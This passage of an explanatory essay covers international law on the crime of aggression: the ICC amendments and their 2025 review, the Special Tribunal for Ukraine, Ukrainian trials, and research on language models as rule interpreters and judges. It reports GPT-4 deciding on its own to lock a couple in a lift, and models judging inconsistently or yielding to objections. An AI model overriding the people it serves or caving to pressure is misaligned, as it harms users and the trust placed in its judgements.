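On the wider reading it can, because acceptance by either side is enough. According to crimeofaggression.info (2026), a website that tracks the amendments, most of the states and experts who have given an opinion hold this view. The opt-out clause supports them, because a government that was already safe without ratifying would have no reason to opt out.

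The narrower reading requires both states to have accepted the amendments. It relies on a general rule in the Rome Statute that an amendment to the crimes the Court can try does not apply to a member that has not accepted it.

In December 2017 the members wrote the narrower reading into the resolution that activated the Court's jurisdiction from 17 July 2018. Kreß, in *On the Activation of ICC Jurisdiction over the Crime of Aggression*, recalls intense negotiations over this point. Trahan, who argues that the restriction is invalid, says Britain and France led the push for it. The resolution also reaffirmed the judges' independence, so they might still choose the wider reading. But the members adopted the text by consensus, and under the law of treaties a later agreement between the parties can determine what a treaty means, so the judges would need strong reasons to disregard it.

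The choice between the two readings makes a large difference. In July 2025 the Court had 125 members, 49 of which had ratified the amendments. There are 15,500 possible combinations of one member attacking another. Leaving aside opt-outs, the wider reading covers 9,800 of these and the narrower reading covers 2,352. Neither covers an attack by or on a non-member.

### Where the Russian case fails

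The Security Council could refer Russia's invasion of Ukraine to the International Criminal Court, but Russia would veto the referral. Without a referral, the Court cannot try Russian leaders for aggression because Russia is not a member. Ukraine accepted the Court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory before the full-scale invasion, and it later joined the Court and ratified the Kampala amendments. These steps don't change the result, because the rule on aggression excludes a non-member's nationals whoever the victim is. The rule also protects the leaders of Belarus, which is not a member either.

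The Court has acted on other crimes in the same war. In March 2023 it issued an arrest warrant for Putin over the deportation of Ukrainian children, which is a war crime. It can try him for the deportations but not for starting the war.

The membership test also excludes the American and Israeli attacks on Iran, since none of the three countries belongs to the Court. Venezuela was a member when American forces seized its president, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo is a member. Neither could have the Court try American or Rwandan leaders for aggression, because the United States and Rwanda are not members.

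### The attempt to change the rules in 2025

The members had promised at Kampala to review the amendments seven years after the Court's jurisdiction began. Costa Rica, Germany, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Vanuatu used the review to propose the same membership test for aggression as for the other crimes. Under their amendment, the Court could act if either the state where the crime took place or the state of the accused had accepted the aggression rules. The amendment would remove the opt-out and the exclusion of non-members. A state could also accept the Court's jurisdiction by a special declaration, without ratifying anything.

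The members met in New York from 7 to 9 July 2025. Germany spoke for 34 supporters of the change, and other countries backed it separately, including the Congo, Ghana, Nigeria, Senegal, Mexico and Peru. France, Britain, Canada, Japan and New Zealand led the opposition. None of the five had ratified the Kampala amendments. Bardelle, in *A Historic Chance Missed*, lists Brazil, Australia, Mali and Uganda among the others that were hesitant or opposed.

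The opponents said they needed more time and that such a large change required consensus. Some worried about having to rewrite domestic law, as the Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Bridging the Jurisdictional Gap* records. Others defended the existing rules as a hard-won compromise.

They also raised a legal difficulty about how the amendment would take effect. The Rome Statute has one procedure that binds every member to an amendment once seven-eighths of them have ratified it, which might impose jurisdiction over aggression on states that had never accepted the definition of the crime. A second procedure binds only the members that accept an amendment, but it is written for changes to the definitions of crimes. Liechtenstein proposed using the second procedure anyway and letting states ratify the new rule together with the Kampala amendments.

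That would have solved most of the procedural problem, but not the political one. A government that rejected the amendment would have no new obligations under it, yet its leaders could face trial if they attacked a country that had accepted it. The same is already true for war crimes, but it would be new for aggression, and it matters most to governments that often send forces abroad. Bardelle suspects that some opponents were worried about exposing their own leaders to prosecution, which seems more plausible for France and Britain than for Japan or New Zealand.

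China and the United States, both observers, also opposed the change. China argued that only the Security Council may determine that aggression has occurred. The United States had imposed sanctions on the Court's prosecutor in February and on four of its judges in June, and it warned members beforehand not to expand the Court's jurisdiction.

More than twenty members did not attend, which would have made the necessary two-thirds majority hard to reach, and many supporters did not want to force a vote. The Assembly of States Parties instead adopted a resolution by consensus, *The review of the amendments on the crime of aggression* (2025), which postponed the decision. Members will take stock at a two-day meeting in 2027 and consider the amendment again at a special session in 2029. They committed to "strengthening the jurisdiction of the Court" over aggression, but could not agree that this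 jurisdiction had a gap. The resolution records only that "many States Parties take the view" that one exists.

France and the other leading opponents had first suggested delaying the reform until two-thirds of the members had ratified the Kampala amendments. The total was still 49 in September 2025, according to crimeofaggression.info's *Status of Ratification and Implementation of the Kampala Amendments* (2025). A group of NGOs told the session that the exclusions and the opt-out were discouraging states from ratifying. If they are right, the opponents' condition would have held up the reform, because enough states were unlikely to ratify without it.

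### A tribunal for one war

Ukrainian officials and lawyers proposed a special tribunal soon after the invasion of February 2022. On 25 June 2025 Ukraine and the Council of Europe signed an agreement to create it, with the tribunal's statute attached.

The tribunal does not need Russia's consent because its authority comes from Ukraine, which may try crimes committed on its own territory, whoever commits them. It will prosecute only the people who bear the greatest responsibility. The Council of Europe's *About the Special Tribunal* says that the definition of the crime follows the Rome Statute and, for this tribunal, includes a "war of aggression" as the 1974 Definition uses the term. An invasion on several fronts should qualify under any reading of that term. The statute sets no start date, so prosecutors may be able to bring charges over events as far back as the seizure of Crimea in 2014.

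Russia will not hand over its leaders, so the statute allows the tribunal to try people in their absence, which the International Criminal Court cannot do. Anyone convicted this way has a right to a new trial. The tribunal will close once it finishes its cases, and a smaller body will take over to guarantee that right.

Ukraine's prosecutors will transfer cases to the tribunal, whose prosecutor can also investigate independently. In *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression enters its "skeleton phase"* (2026), an article on the news site Justice Info, the Austrian law professor Astrid Reisinger Coracini sees a tension in this arrangement. An independent prosecutor could add or drop suspects against Ukraine's wishes, but if the prosecutor only followed Ukraine's choices, the prosecution would hardly be international. Gabija Grigaitė-Daugirdė, a former Lithuanian deputy minister who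 worked on the project, asks what would happen if Ukraine decided for political reasons not to refer a case against President Lukashenko of Belarus.

### The president, the prime minister and the foreign minister

International law protects officials from foreign courts in two ways. Functional immunity covers what any official does on the state's behalf, and it continues after the official leaves office. Personal immunity covers everything a serving head of state, head of government or foreign minister does, but it ends when they leave office.

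The statute removes functional immunity, so Russia's defence minister at the time of the invasion and its chief of the general staff could be tried, even in their absence. It keeps personal immunity, which protects Putin, Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin and Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov. The prosecutor may investigate these three and submit an indictment, but the pre-trial judge must suspend the proceedings without confirming it.

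This limit is strange for a crime that only leaders can commit. Reisinger Coracini predicts that it will frustrate the many Ukrainians who expect the tribunal to pursue the most senior leaders. The negotiators had a legal reason for the rule. In 2002 the International Court of Justice held that a serving foreign minister is immune from the courts of other countries, although not necessarily from an international court. Judges might well have disagreed about whether a tribunal that one country set up with a regional organisation was international enough. The compromise keeps the tribunal's first cases from depending on that question, but it also gives Putin another reason to stay in office.

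The removal of functional immunity is also open to challenge, because lawyers still dispute how far that immunity extends to international crimes. Reisinger Coracini hopes the tribunal's judges will issue a thorough ruling very early.

### Ten ratifications and no budget

A separate agreement sets up the committee of states that will run the tribunal, approve its budget and choose its judges and prosecutor. Thirty-four members of the Council of Europe adopted the agreement in Chișinău on 15 May 2026, together with Australia, Costa Rica and the European Union. Most of them still needed domestic approval to join.

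Ukraine's parliament approved joining the agreement on the Special Tribunal's Management Committee on 25 November 2026, with 293 votes in favour, and President Zelensky signed the law three days later. According to h.ua's *Рада ратифікувала приєднання України до угоди про Керівний комітет Спеціального трибуналу* (2026), Ukraine was the tenth state to complete its procedures, after Britain, Estonia, Iceland, Lithuania, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden.

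The Council of Europe's *Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine* (2026) gives the number of participants needed as "higher than 16". That means at least seventeen, though Ukrainian news reports usually say sixteen. The participants must also find the budget acceptable, and the major contributors must all agree. France, Germany and Italy will probably be among those contributors, but they were not on the November list.

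The tribunal has no final budget yet. An advance team with €10 million from the EU is preparing it over two years, and Council of Europe officials hope to settle the outline of its costs by early 2027. A small "skeleton" tribunal comes next. The full tribunal needs a further decision by two-thirds of the committee's members, again including every major contributor. ZMINA's *Netherlands to host full Special Tribunal on Russia's aggression against Ukraine* (2026) reports that the Netherlands has agreed to host the full tribunal through to the trials.

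Russia has no vote on the tribunal, but each of the tribunal's largest government funders has something close to a veto. A funder that wanted better relations with Moscow could delay the trials without openly opposing them. Even without such a delay, a trial before 2028 looks unlikely.

### Would a peace deal end the prosecutions?

In November 2025, a 28-point American peace plan proposed "full amnesty" for everyone involved in the war. The 20-point version that Zelensky presented in December left out the amnesty.

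An amnesty clause would threaten the Special Tribunal more than the International Criminal Court, because the tribunal depends on Ukraine's jurisdiction and on case files from Ukrainian prosecutors. It is unclear whether the tribunal's judges would have to respect an amnesty. But if Ukraine had promised one, its prosecutors could stop sending cases, and the governments funding the tribunal might consider the matter closed.

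Supporters of an amnesty can argue that leaders who expect a trial have less reason to make peace. That argument is serious when thousands of people are dying, but it is weaker than usual here. Putin is safe from trial at this tribunal while he stays in office, whether or not the fighting goes on, and the generals and ministers who could be tried have much less say over when the war ends.

### Selective and regional justice

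France, Britain and Canada support a tribunal for Russia's leaders but opposed the amendment that would have exposed the leaders of other countries, including their own, to prosecution. Trahan calls this "extraordinarily hypocritical" and quotes Robert Jackson, who said at Nuremberg that the law must also condemn aggression by the nations "which sit here now in judgment". Bardelle doubts that Western governments would support a similar tribunal for a war in which they had little at stake.

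The tribunal's defenders have a good case for creating it. The 2025 amendment would not have applied retroactively to the 2022 invasion, and Grigaitė-Daugirdė adds that the Security Council could not enforce the law because the aggressor was a permanent member. If the only alternative to this tribunal was no trial at all, the failure to prosecute other wars is not a reason to let this one go unpunished.

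But that answer does not explain the vote in New York, because a government can support both a special tribunal for a past war and a general rule for future ones, as Germany did. France, Britain and Canada will have another chance to support the general rule in 2029. If they refuse again, the charge of selectivity will be much harder to answer.

Critics can also object that the tribunal is a European project. Australia and Costa Rica were the only participants from other continents in May 2026, and twelve members of the Council of Europe, among them Hungary, Serbia and Turkey, did not take part. This matters less in law than it seems, because the tribunal's authority comes from Ukraine, not Europe. The General Assembly's 2022 vote also shows that most of the world regarded the invasion as aggression. Wider membership would still help in practice, since a country outside the agreement has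 less reason to arrest a suspect who visits it.

Some Ukrainians doubt the tribunal for more practical reasons. Nadia Volkova, who directs the Ukrainian Legal Advisory Group, an NGO, told Justice Info that the tribunal has an aspiration but no strategy, and that few people trust it yet. For example, the statute does not define who counts as a victim. The victims could be particular people or the whole country, and the judges cannot copy Nuremberg or Tokyo because neither gave victims a comparable role.

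### Ukraine's own trials

Ukrainian courts have been trying people for aggression since 2015. Article 437 of Ukraine's criminal code follows the Nuremberg model and covers planning, preparing, starting and waging a war of aggression. It does not specify who can commit the crime, so prosecutors at first used it against almost anyone who fought on the Russian side.

*How Ukraine prosecutes the crime of aggression*, another Justice Info article, describes the first verdict. In 2015 a court in the Donetsk region convicted two people. Vladimir Starkov, a Russian soldier who managed ammunition for a separatist unit, received fourteen years, and a Ukrainian who repaired the unit's trucks and transported weapons received ten. That December Ukraine pardoned Starkov and exchanged him for a captured intelligence officer. By the end of 2017 courts had issued at least seven verdicts under Ukraine's aggression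 law. Those convicted included a checkpoint guard and a tank gunner.

Some judges began to object to convicting people in minor roles. In June 2017 one dissented from the conviction of a man who had guarded warehouses and dug trenches, arguing that waging a war means commanding troops or carrying out military plans. Other courts acquitted a cook and a man who repaired equipment. But courts kept convicting ordinary soldiers until 2021, so the outcome depended heavily on which court heard the case.

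Courts also tried more senior people. In 2019 a court convicted Ukraine's former president, Viktor Yanukovych, in his absence as an accomplice to aggression. After fleeing Kyiv, he had signed a letter on 1 March 2014 asking Putin to send troops, and Russia read the letter out at the UN to justify its intervention. Yanukovych would probably not qualify even as an accomplice under the Rome Statute, because he did not control the Russian state.

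On 28 February 2024, Ukraine's Supreme Court settled who can commit the crime of aggression. The defendants, members of a separatist militia in Luhansk, had shelled Ukrainian positions and abducted civilians on their superiors' orders. The court held that the crime requires someone who can control or command political or military action, or significantly influence the relevant decisions, through authority, resources or social status. It therefore quashed their convictions for aggression but upheld the others.

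This is still wider than the Rome Statute's test and closer to the older "shape or influence" test. SUD.UA's *Supreme Court* (2026) reports that Stanislav Kravchenko, the head of the Supreme Court, has said business figures can be liable if they help the aggressor by making weapons or building strategic facilities.

Since the full-scale invasion, Ukrainian courts have issued six verdicts for aggression, all against absent defendants. Five senior figures received fifteen years each: a former commander of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, three National Guard generals and the transport minister, Vitaly Savelyev, who supplied railway wagons for troops and ammunition. The sixth verdict is harder to reconcile with the 2024 ruling, because the court did not examine whether the defendant could have influenced the war. It gave twelve years to Oleksiy Tereshchenko, the captain of a cargo ship that carried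 two air defence systems and eleven trucks from Syria to Russia.

In August 2026, nine more cases were pending, and prosecutors had charged at least 293 officials. Andrii Yakovlev, a lawyer at the Media Initiative for Human Rights in Ukraine, suggests sending the top leaders to the Special Tribunal and trying the others in Ukraine, and wants prosecutors to start sorting the cases now. His colleague Anna Rassamakhina estimates that a significant number of the defendants in Ukraine might not meet the Rome Statute's test. The tribunal has adopted that statute's definition, so only a Ukrainian court could convict many of them of aggression.

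## Should a ban on aggression be a precise rule or an open standard?

A legal ban is a rule if it specifies in advance which acts it forbids, and a standard if it leaves part of that judgement to whoever applies it. For aggression, a rule works best for acts that almost every government already condemns, such as invasion, while a standard is useful mainly for excusing trivial cases. With AI systems, either kind of ban could take much less work to apply. But in experiments, different language models have given conflicting answers about vague rules, and skilful advocates have often changed the models' answers.

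### How each kind of ban goes wrong

*Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) defines a rule as a generalisation that decision-makers follow even when it gives the wrong result. Suppose the law sets the minimum driving age at sixteen to keep irresponsible drivers off the road. The limit excludes some fifteen-year-olds who would drive responsibly and allows some adults who don't. An official who made exceptions for responsible fifteen-year-olds would be using the age limit only as a rule of thumb.

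Schauer contrasts a police officer who may ticket only people driving faster than 55 miles per hour with one whose orders are to "ensure safe driving". The second officer can allow for fog or an empty road, but can also be careless, biased or wrong about what is safe. Errors under a standard therefore come from the person who applies it. Choosing between a rule and a standard also determines who has the power to decide, since with a speed limit the legislature decides what speeds are safe.

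Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that a rule usually takes more effort to write than a standard, because the lawmaker has to work out its content before anyone acts. A standard takes more effort to use, because everyone who wants to obey it, and every judge who applies it, has to work out what it requires. People are also more likely to comply with a rule, because they can find out more easily what it requires.

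One formula can combine these costs and errors:

Total cost = drafting cost + number of cases × (application cost + expected error cost)

The expected error cost is the chance of a wrong decision multiplied by the harm it does. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting cost | 100 | 20 |
| Application cost per case | 1 | 6 |
| Expected error cost per case | 4 | 3 |
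| Total for 10 cases | 150 | 110 |
| Total for 20 cases | 200 | 200 |
| Total for 50 cases | 350 | 470 |

The rule costs 80 more to write but 4 less per case, errors included, so it is the better choice only if there are more than twenty cases. This also depends on how well the rule fits the cases. If its errors cost 9 per case instead of 4, the standard would cost less for any number of cases.

Governments have to interpret the ban on aggression whenever they consider using force, which happens far more often than formal decisions about aggression. The rarity of formal decisions is therefore a weak reason to prefer a standard. Mistakes also do so much harm that drafting costs hardly matter, since even two decades of committee meetings cost less than a short war. The choice between a rule and a standard therefore depends mainly on which produces fewer serious errors.

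### Placing the three texts on the scale

The 1933 definition is the closest to a pure rule because it combined a fixed list of five acts with a first-use test. It could make a small country the aggressor for acting first against an enemy about to attack, and it did not cover subversion without armed bands. But its clause on armed bands contained an open standard, the duty to take "all the measures in its power".

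The 1974 Definition also lists acts of aggression, but for the Security Council the list is only a rule of thumb. Article 2 lets the Council decide that a listed act was not aggression, and Article 4 lets it decide that an unlisted act was. Schauer's example of a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign illustrates both powers. Letting in a well-behaved guide dog corrects a rule that covers too much, as Article 2 allows, and keeping out a bear corrects one that covers too little, as Article 4 allows.

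Schauer observes that officials seem to claim less power when they narrow a rule than when they extend it, though he warns that this depends on how much one fears official mistakes. If the Council may only shorten the list of acts of aggression, a government can plan on being safe as long as it avoids the listed acts. It loses that assurance if the Council may also lengthen the list.

The Kampala amendments combine a rule with a standard by adding a "manifest" threshold to the 1974 list. The threshold's main effect is to exclude cases, which reduces wrongful convictions but lets more guilty leaders escape conviction. That is reasonable for a criminal court, where a mistake can send an innocent person to prison, but it would be a poor choice for a body responsible for stopping invasions, since its worst mistake would be failing to act.

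### Vagueness as the price of agreement

This theory suits a lawmaker who wants to minimize the total burden on everyone, but each state negotiating a definition of aggression wanted to minimize its own. A permanent member of the Security Council has little to fear from a standard that the Council applies, because it can veto any finding against itself. A state that expects hostile judges will prefer a rule, as the Soviet Union did in 1933.

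The formula also assumes that lawmakers can get a precise text if they spend enough on it. In a negotiation, they may not be able to agree on one. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, note that ambiguous wording can help lawmakers to agree, because each can support the meaning they prefer. Julius Stone made the same point as a criticism of the 1974 Definition. Only twelve states accepted the much more precise definition of 1933, whereas the General Assembly adopted the vaguer 1974 Definition by consensus.

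Vague wording can be worth accepting if it affects only marginal cases. But the 1974 negotiators also used it for the central question of when the state that fired first is the aggressor, where it did more harm.

### Could machines turn a standard into rules?

Casey and Niblett (2017) argue in *The Death of Rules and Standards* that technology will make it unnecessary to choose between the two. Lawmakers would state a goal, and machines would use predictions to translate it into a huge catalogue of simple commands, called micro-directives. Each person would receive the command for their exact situation, which would be as clear as a rule and as flexible as a standard. For example, a driver might see the legal speed for that road in the current weather, instead of a fixed speed limit or an instruction to drive safely.

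In the invented example, if machines applied the law at no cost, the standard would be cheaper for any number of cases, because it costs less to write and its errors cost 3 per case against the rule's 4. If machines also drafted the law at no cost, only the cost of errors would matter. But if the machines applied the standard badly, so that its errors cost 8 per case, and drafting costs stayed at their original level, the rule would again become the better choice after twenty cases.

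A micro-directive on aggression might tell a government whether its troops may chase raiders three kilometres over a border tonight. This would remove much of the uncertainty about armed attacks and frontier incidents, which would help governments that want to obey the law as well as those that want to go exactly as far as it allows.

A more basic difficulty is that the machine would have little data from which to make predictions. Traffic authorities have records of millions of accidents, but courts have decided very few cases about aggression, and the Security Council has never formally found an act of aggression. The machine would also need a goal that the parties had agreed on. In 1974 the delegates did not agree on whether a state's purposes mattered, so no amount of computing could have found an agreed answer.

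### How often do models agree about a rule?

He and colleagues open with a conversation in which they asked GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The laws forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. When a couple who seemed unaware of a deadly epidemic asked to go to the lobby, the model decided to lock them in. After the researchers said some time had passed, it let the couple out, reasoning that keeping them there might now do more harm.

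The main experiments by He and colleagues used 56 principles adapted from the "constitution" that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. Five other models, all with publicly available weights, judged whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each principle. Two were versions of Qwen, two of Gemma and one of Llama. Across 1,000 conversations, at least one model disagreed with the others more than half the time on 20 of the 56 principles. For two of those principles, including one requiring a reply to show "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was above 85 per cent.

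The researchers then tried two remedies on 5,000 conversations. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all the judgements agree and 1 when they split evenly between two answers.

The first remedy was to tell the models how to read the text. The researchers took twelve methods that lawyers use to interpret statutes, such as reading words narrowly or according to their purpose, and tested them on the five principles that had divided the models most. Disagreement was highest, or nearly so, when the models had no method to follow. Many methods reduced disagreement over a principle about not making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the one about humanity's benefit.

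The second remedy was to rewrite the principles. This produced much larger reductions, although on a different set of five:

| Principle, in brief | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose torture and slavery | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, family and property | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and speech | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
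| Minimise long-term risks to humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These figures come from one model, Qwen2.5-32B, reading each principle in twelve ways. They show that clearer wording can make the method of reading matter much less, but they don't show that different models would agree.

Some of the changes in the chosen rewrites seem important, though most of the seven people who reviewed them saw no substantial change in meaning. For example, a duty to "discourage and oppose" torture became a ban on promoting or condoning it, so a reply that never mentioned torture would now comply. The drafters of the 1974 Definition made a similar change when they dropped the 1933 duty to act against armed bands and kept a clause on sending them. It is easier to agree on whether someone has broken a prohibition than on whether they have done enough to meet a duty, but the narrower text also requires less.

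### Models as judges

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had behaved the same way, whereas sympathy had influenced the judges. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked. They called GPT-4o a "formalist judge", meaning one that applies the law as written regardless of who the parties are.

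The two scholars later tested a newer model, GPT-5, on a technical dispute about which state's law governed a case. Some versions of the dispute used a rule and others a standard. GPT-5 made no legal errors under either. Human judges made errors under both. They followed the law somewhat more often under the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A formalist AI judge would be well suited to applying the 1933 definition, because it would ignore the attacker's complaints about debts, boycotts or bad government. It would be less suited to deciding whether a conquest with few deaths was a "manifest" violation, because there is hardly any precedent to follow. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025) concludes that AI should support human judges and not try to replicate everything they do.

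GPT-5's perfect record also came from questions with a correct legal answer. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) chose questions without one, taken from fifteen appeals in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for each side, and twenty set-ups of the same or other models then decided who should win. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so a judging model unaffected by the quality of advocacy would have picked each advocate about half the time.

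Every judge tended to favour the stronger advocate, who typically won between 58 and 71 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. For the large commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, the range was about 60 to 63 per cent. Some influence is desirable, since a judge should be open to persuasion. But swapping the order in which the parties appeared changed between 11 and 58 per cent of the results, and openness to persuasion does not justify that.

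An unreliable judge can look steady. With minimal reasoning, the small model GPT-5-nano was the judge least affected by the quality of the advocates, but it changed 58 per cent of its decisions when the order changed. Suttle and Lillis suspect that it could not tell strong arguments from weak ones and was choosing largely at random.

The larger models did better when given only one side's argument. After each model had decided a case without any arguments, the researchers gave it an argument for the opposite result. The large commercial models changed their decisions in 7 to 19 per cent of cases, and most of the others did so in more than 70 per cent. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which changed its decision in 55 to 66 per cent of cases when it could see its own earlier answer followed by a user's objection. A government arguing with an AI enforcer would be in much the same position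 as that user.

Newer models therefore seem better at applying clear law and harder to sway, but in late 2025 they still had trouble with the kind of question a standard leaves open. These experiments did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better. Better reasoning should make the order of the parties matter less, but it cannot supply a correct answer where the law has none. When Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates to compare the arguments, the graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs.

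### When every model gives the same answer

Suppose that five models all gave the answer that an attacker remains the presumed aggressor after a Security Council veto. The entropy of their answers would be zero, but the answers would match Mexico's reading of Article 2, which the American delegate rejected. The models' agreement would not mean that the United States had consented to that reading.

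Models can agree because they learned from similar texts or because they share a habit of interpretation. The five models that He and colleagues tested all tended to read principles broadly. If models read a ban on aggression that way, they might count acts that the negotiators had left out, such as economic blockades. The researchers acknowledge that more consistent judgements do not necessarily match the rulemaker's intent.

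A shared mistake is also harder to notice than a disagreement. Coan and Surden (2025) warn of the "seeming neutrality and objectivity" of legal analysis by language models, which they compare to a hope, going back at least to Jeremy Bentham, of removing human subjectivity from judging. When human judges disagree, they often write dissents, which show the losing side where the law is open to argument. Thousands of copies of one model might repeat a contestable reading in every case without a dissent.

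Models may be more useful before states adopt a text than afterwards. Negotiators could test a draft on thousands of hypothetical border incidents, see which clauses the models interpret differently, and rewrite them. In 1974 such a test would probably have identified "substantial involvement" and "other relevant circumstances" within minutes, but the delegates already knew those phrases were ambiguous and chose to keep them.

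## What would a ban on aggression need if an AI enforced it?

An AI enforcer would need a short list of forbidden acts that all parties understood in the same way, and the power to halt fighting before anyone had decided who was to blame. It would also need a way to correct its mistakes and to change the text of the ban. Existing proposals concentrate on enforcement and leave most of the wording open.

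### What the proposals contain

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040*. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a proposal to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. A supplement on governing space mentions in passing that every probe sent to another star might carry an AI "nightwatchman" to stop the colony from seizing others' resources.

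Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, concludes in *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) that enforcement of a ban on aggression has to be local and has to prevent violations, because nobody can punish them afterwards. If an aggressor conquered a distant galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and none of them would have much reason to go and punish it.

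Each nightwatchman would therefore remain stronger than anyone else in its star system. It would monitor heavy industry and new AI systems, and it would let no probe leave without a copy of itself. It would enforce a universal code with three rules: respect property rights, do not destroy the universe, and do not create astronomical suffering. The inhabitants would govern themselves in all other matters.

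Forethought leaves open who would choose the prohibitions and how. The rule on property also leaves ownership undefined, and a nightwatchman cannot tell whether someone is seizing another's resources unless it knows who owns them. The 1933 definition avoided this problem by protecting whatever territory a state actually governed. The supplement discusses ways to choose prohibitions, but it also leaves hard definitions for later. According to a comment on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the forum post that announced the scenario, the supplement acknowledges that a superintelligence might need "non-trivial reflection" to define the exact limits of torture and slavery.

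Eric Neyman, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a similar system for Earth in July 2025, in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. His AI would prevent invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism. It would first warn a government that its invasion would fail. If the government went ahead, the AI would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. Neyman leaves unclear cases to a panel or to instructions agreed in advance. He also reluctantly accepts that China might demand an exception for Taiwan.

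*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) proposes a way to apply old rules to new cases. The Bible's writers recorded too little of their thinking for anyone to consult them about modern technology. A future institution could preserve copies of human minds, or an AI that had discussed many borderline cases with the founders. Whenever a new case arose, it could start a fresh copy and ask. The proposal does not settle whose minds to keep. If the copies cannot agree, the institution could choose an option that is "suboptimal but definitely non-catastrophic". When an army is about to cross a border, however, there may be no such option.

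The system in Maas and Olasunkanmi's *Treaty-Following AI* would not police anyone else. It would carry out a government's instructions but refuse any action that breached a chosen treaty. Before acting, it would:

1. look for treaty provisions that the action might breach
2. work out the plausible readings of each provision
3. consult other law or the rulings of an arbitral body if the text was unclear
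4. estimate how likely a breach was
5. refuse if that likelihood exceeded an "acceptable legal risk"

Maas and Olasunkanmi do not prescribe what the treaty should contain or how much risk of illegality is acceptable. In self-defence, the accepted level of risk could decide whether a system fires. A defence system allowed to act only when the chance of illegality was 5 per cent or less would probably never fire before an attack had begun, because lawyers still disagree about whether firing first is lawful.

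### A draft clause and five cases

The following clause is short enough for a universal code:

> No community may be the first to use armed force against another, or on territory that another governs. A community that sends others to attack, or directs or helps plan their attack, counts as an attacker itself. Forcibly blocking a community's trade with third parties counts as armed force, but refusing to trade with it or trying to persuade its members does not. No grievance or good cause excuses a breach. Force used in reply must be necessary to stop the attack and proportionate to it.

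The clause protects any community that governs territory, whether or not others recognise it, so it would cover Taiwan unless the parties wrote in an exception. Each of the other choices in the clause has drawbacks, and so does its alternative.

| Case | Drafting option | What it gets wrong | Legal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First strike | Ban every first use of force | Forbids destroying missiles that are about to launch | 1933 definition |
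| First strike | Allow force against an imminent attack | Permits an attacker to invent a threat | Article 51 of the Charter, on the middle reading |
| Proxy raid | Count only raids the sponsor directed | Permits a sponsor to plan a campaign and leave each raid to the fighters | Effective control test in *Nicaragua* |
| Proxy raid | Count any support | Makes an aggressor of a community that sent only money | Fifth act of the 1933 definition |
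| Covert influence campaign | Cover armed force only | Permits fake citizens to swing an election | 1974 Definition |
| Covert influence campaign | Ban hostile propaganda | Forbids honest reporting and criticism from abroad | Assembly declaration of 1981 |
| Trade embargo | Leave out refusals to trade | Permits a sole supplier to ruin its customer | 1974 Definition |
| Trade embargo | Ban severe economic pressure | Forbids sanctions strong enough to stop an invader | Bolivia's draft of 1952 |
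| Help to an oppressed group | Allow no exception | Forbids arming people who face mass killing | Annex to the 1933 definition |
| Help to an oppressed group | Exempt struggles for self-determination | Permits an invader to sponsor separatists and then "rescue" them | Article 7 of the 1974 Definition, on its widest reading |

The draft takes the first option in every case except the proxy raid, where it uses a test close to the Yugoslavia tribunal's overall control test. Some of these choices would be easier to defend if an AI enforced the ban, and others would be harder.

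A complete ban on first strikes would be less dangerous for threatened states than it is now if an AI enforced it. States want an exception for imminent attacks because nobody else is likely to stop the attack in time. If an enforcer could stop it, the threatened community would call for help instead of striking first. This works only if the enforcer is close by and stronger than the attacker. Forethought requires both, but a treaty-following agent offers no such protection.

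An enforcer could intercept weapons bound for a proxy force without deciding whether the sponsor was responsible for the force's raids. The parties could make supplying weapons a separate and lesser breach, much as the International Court of Justice did in *Nicaragua*. The fighters might also be AI systems. Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that a state has effective control over the agents it runs, because it supplies their computing power and can switch them off in the middle of an operation. That would make attribution easier than it was for the contras. But if the sponsor gave the rebels a copy to run on their own machines, it could no longer switch the system off, and attribution would be difficult again.

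Leaving influence campaigns out of the definition would probably do more harm than it did in 1974. A commenter on Neyman's proposal warned that one power could use a superintelligence to disrupt another's culture, and thought it would be hard to tell legitimate influence from illegitimate. Another commenter, discussing *AI 2040 Plan A*, expected a rule against brainwashing to be harder to define than rules against slavery and torture. A separate rule could forbid a community's agents from posing as members of another community, with public exposure as the only penalty, because wrongly exposing someone does much less damage than wrongly disarming them.

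The line between refusing to trade and blocking trade is easy to observe, but it favours suppliers. If a remote settlement bought all its fuel from one neighbour and that neighbour stopped selling, the settlement could not find another supplier in time. Forethought's code would not help the settlement, because an owner who withholds goods is exercising a property right. A separate agreement could require suppliers of essentials to give long notice before they stop selling.

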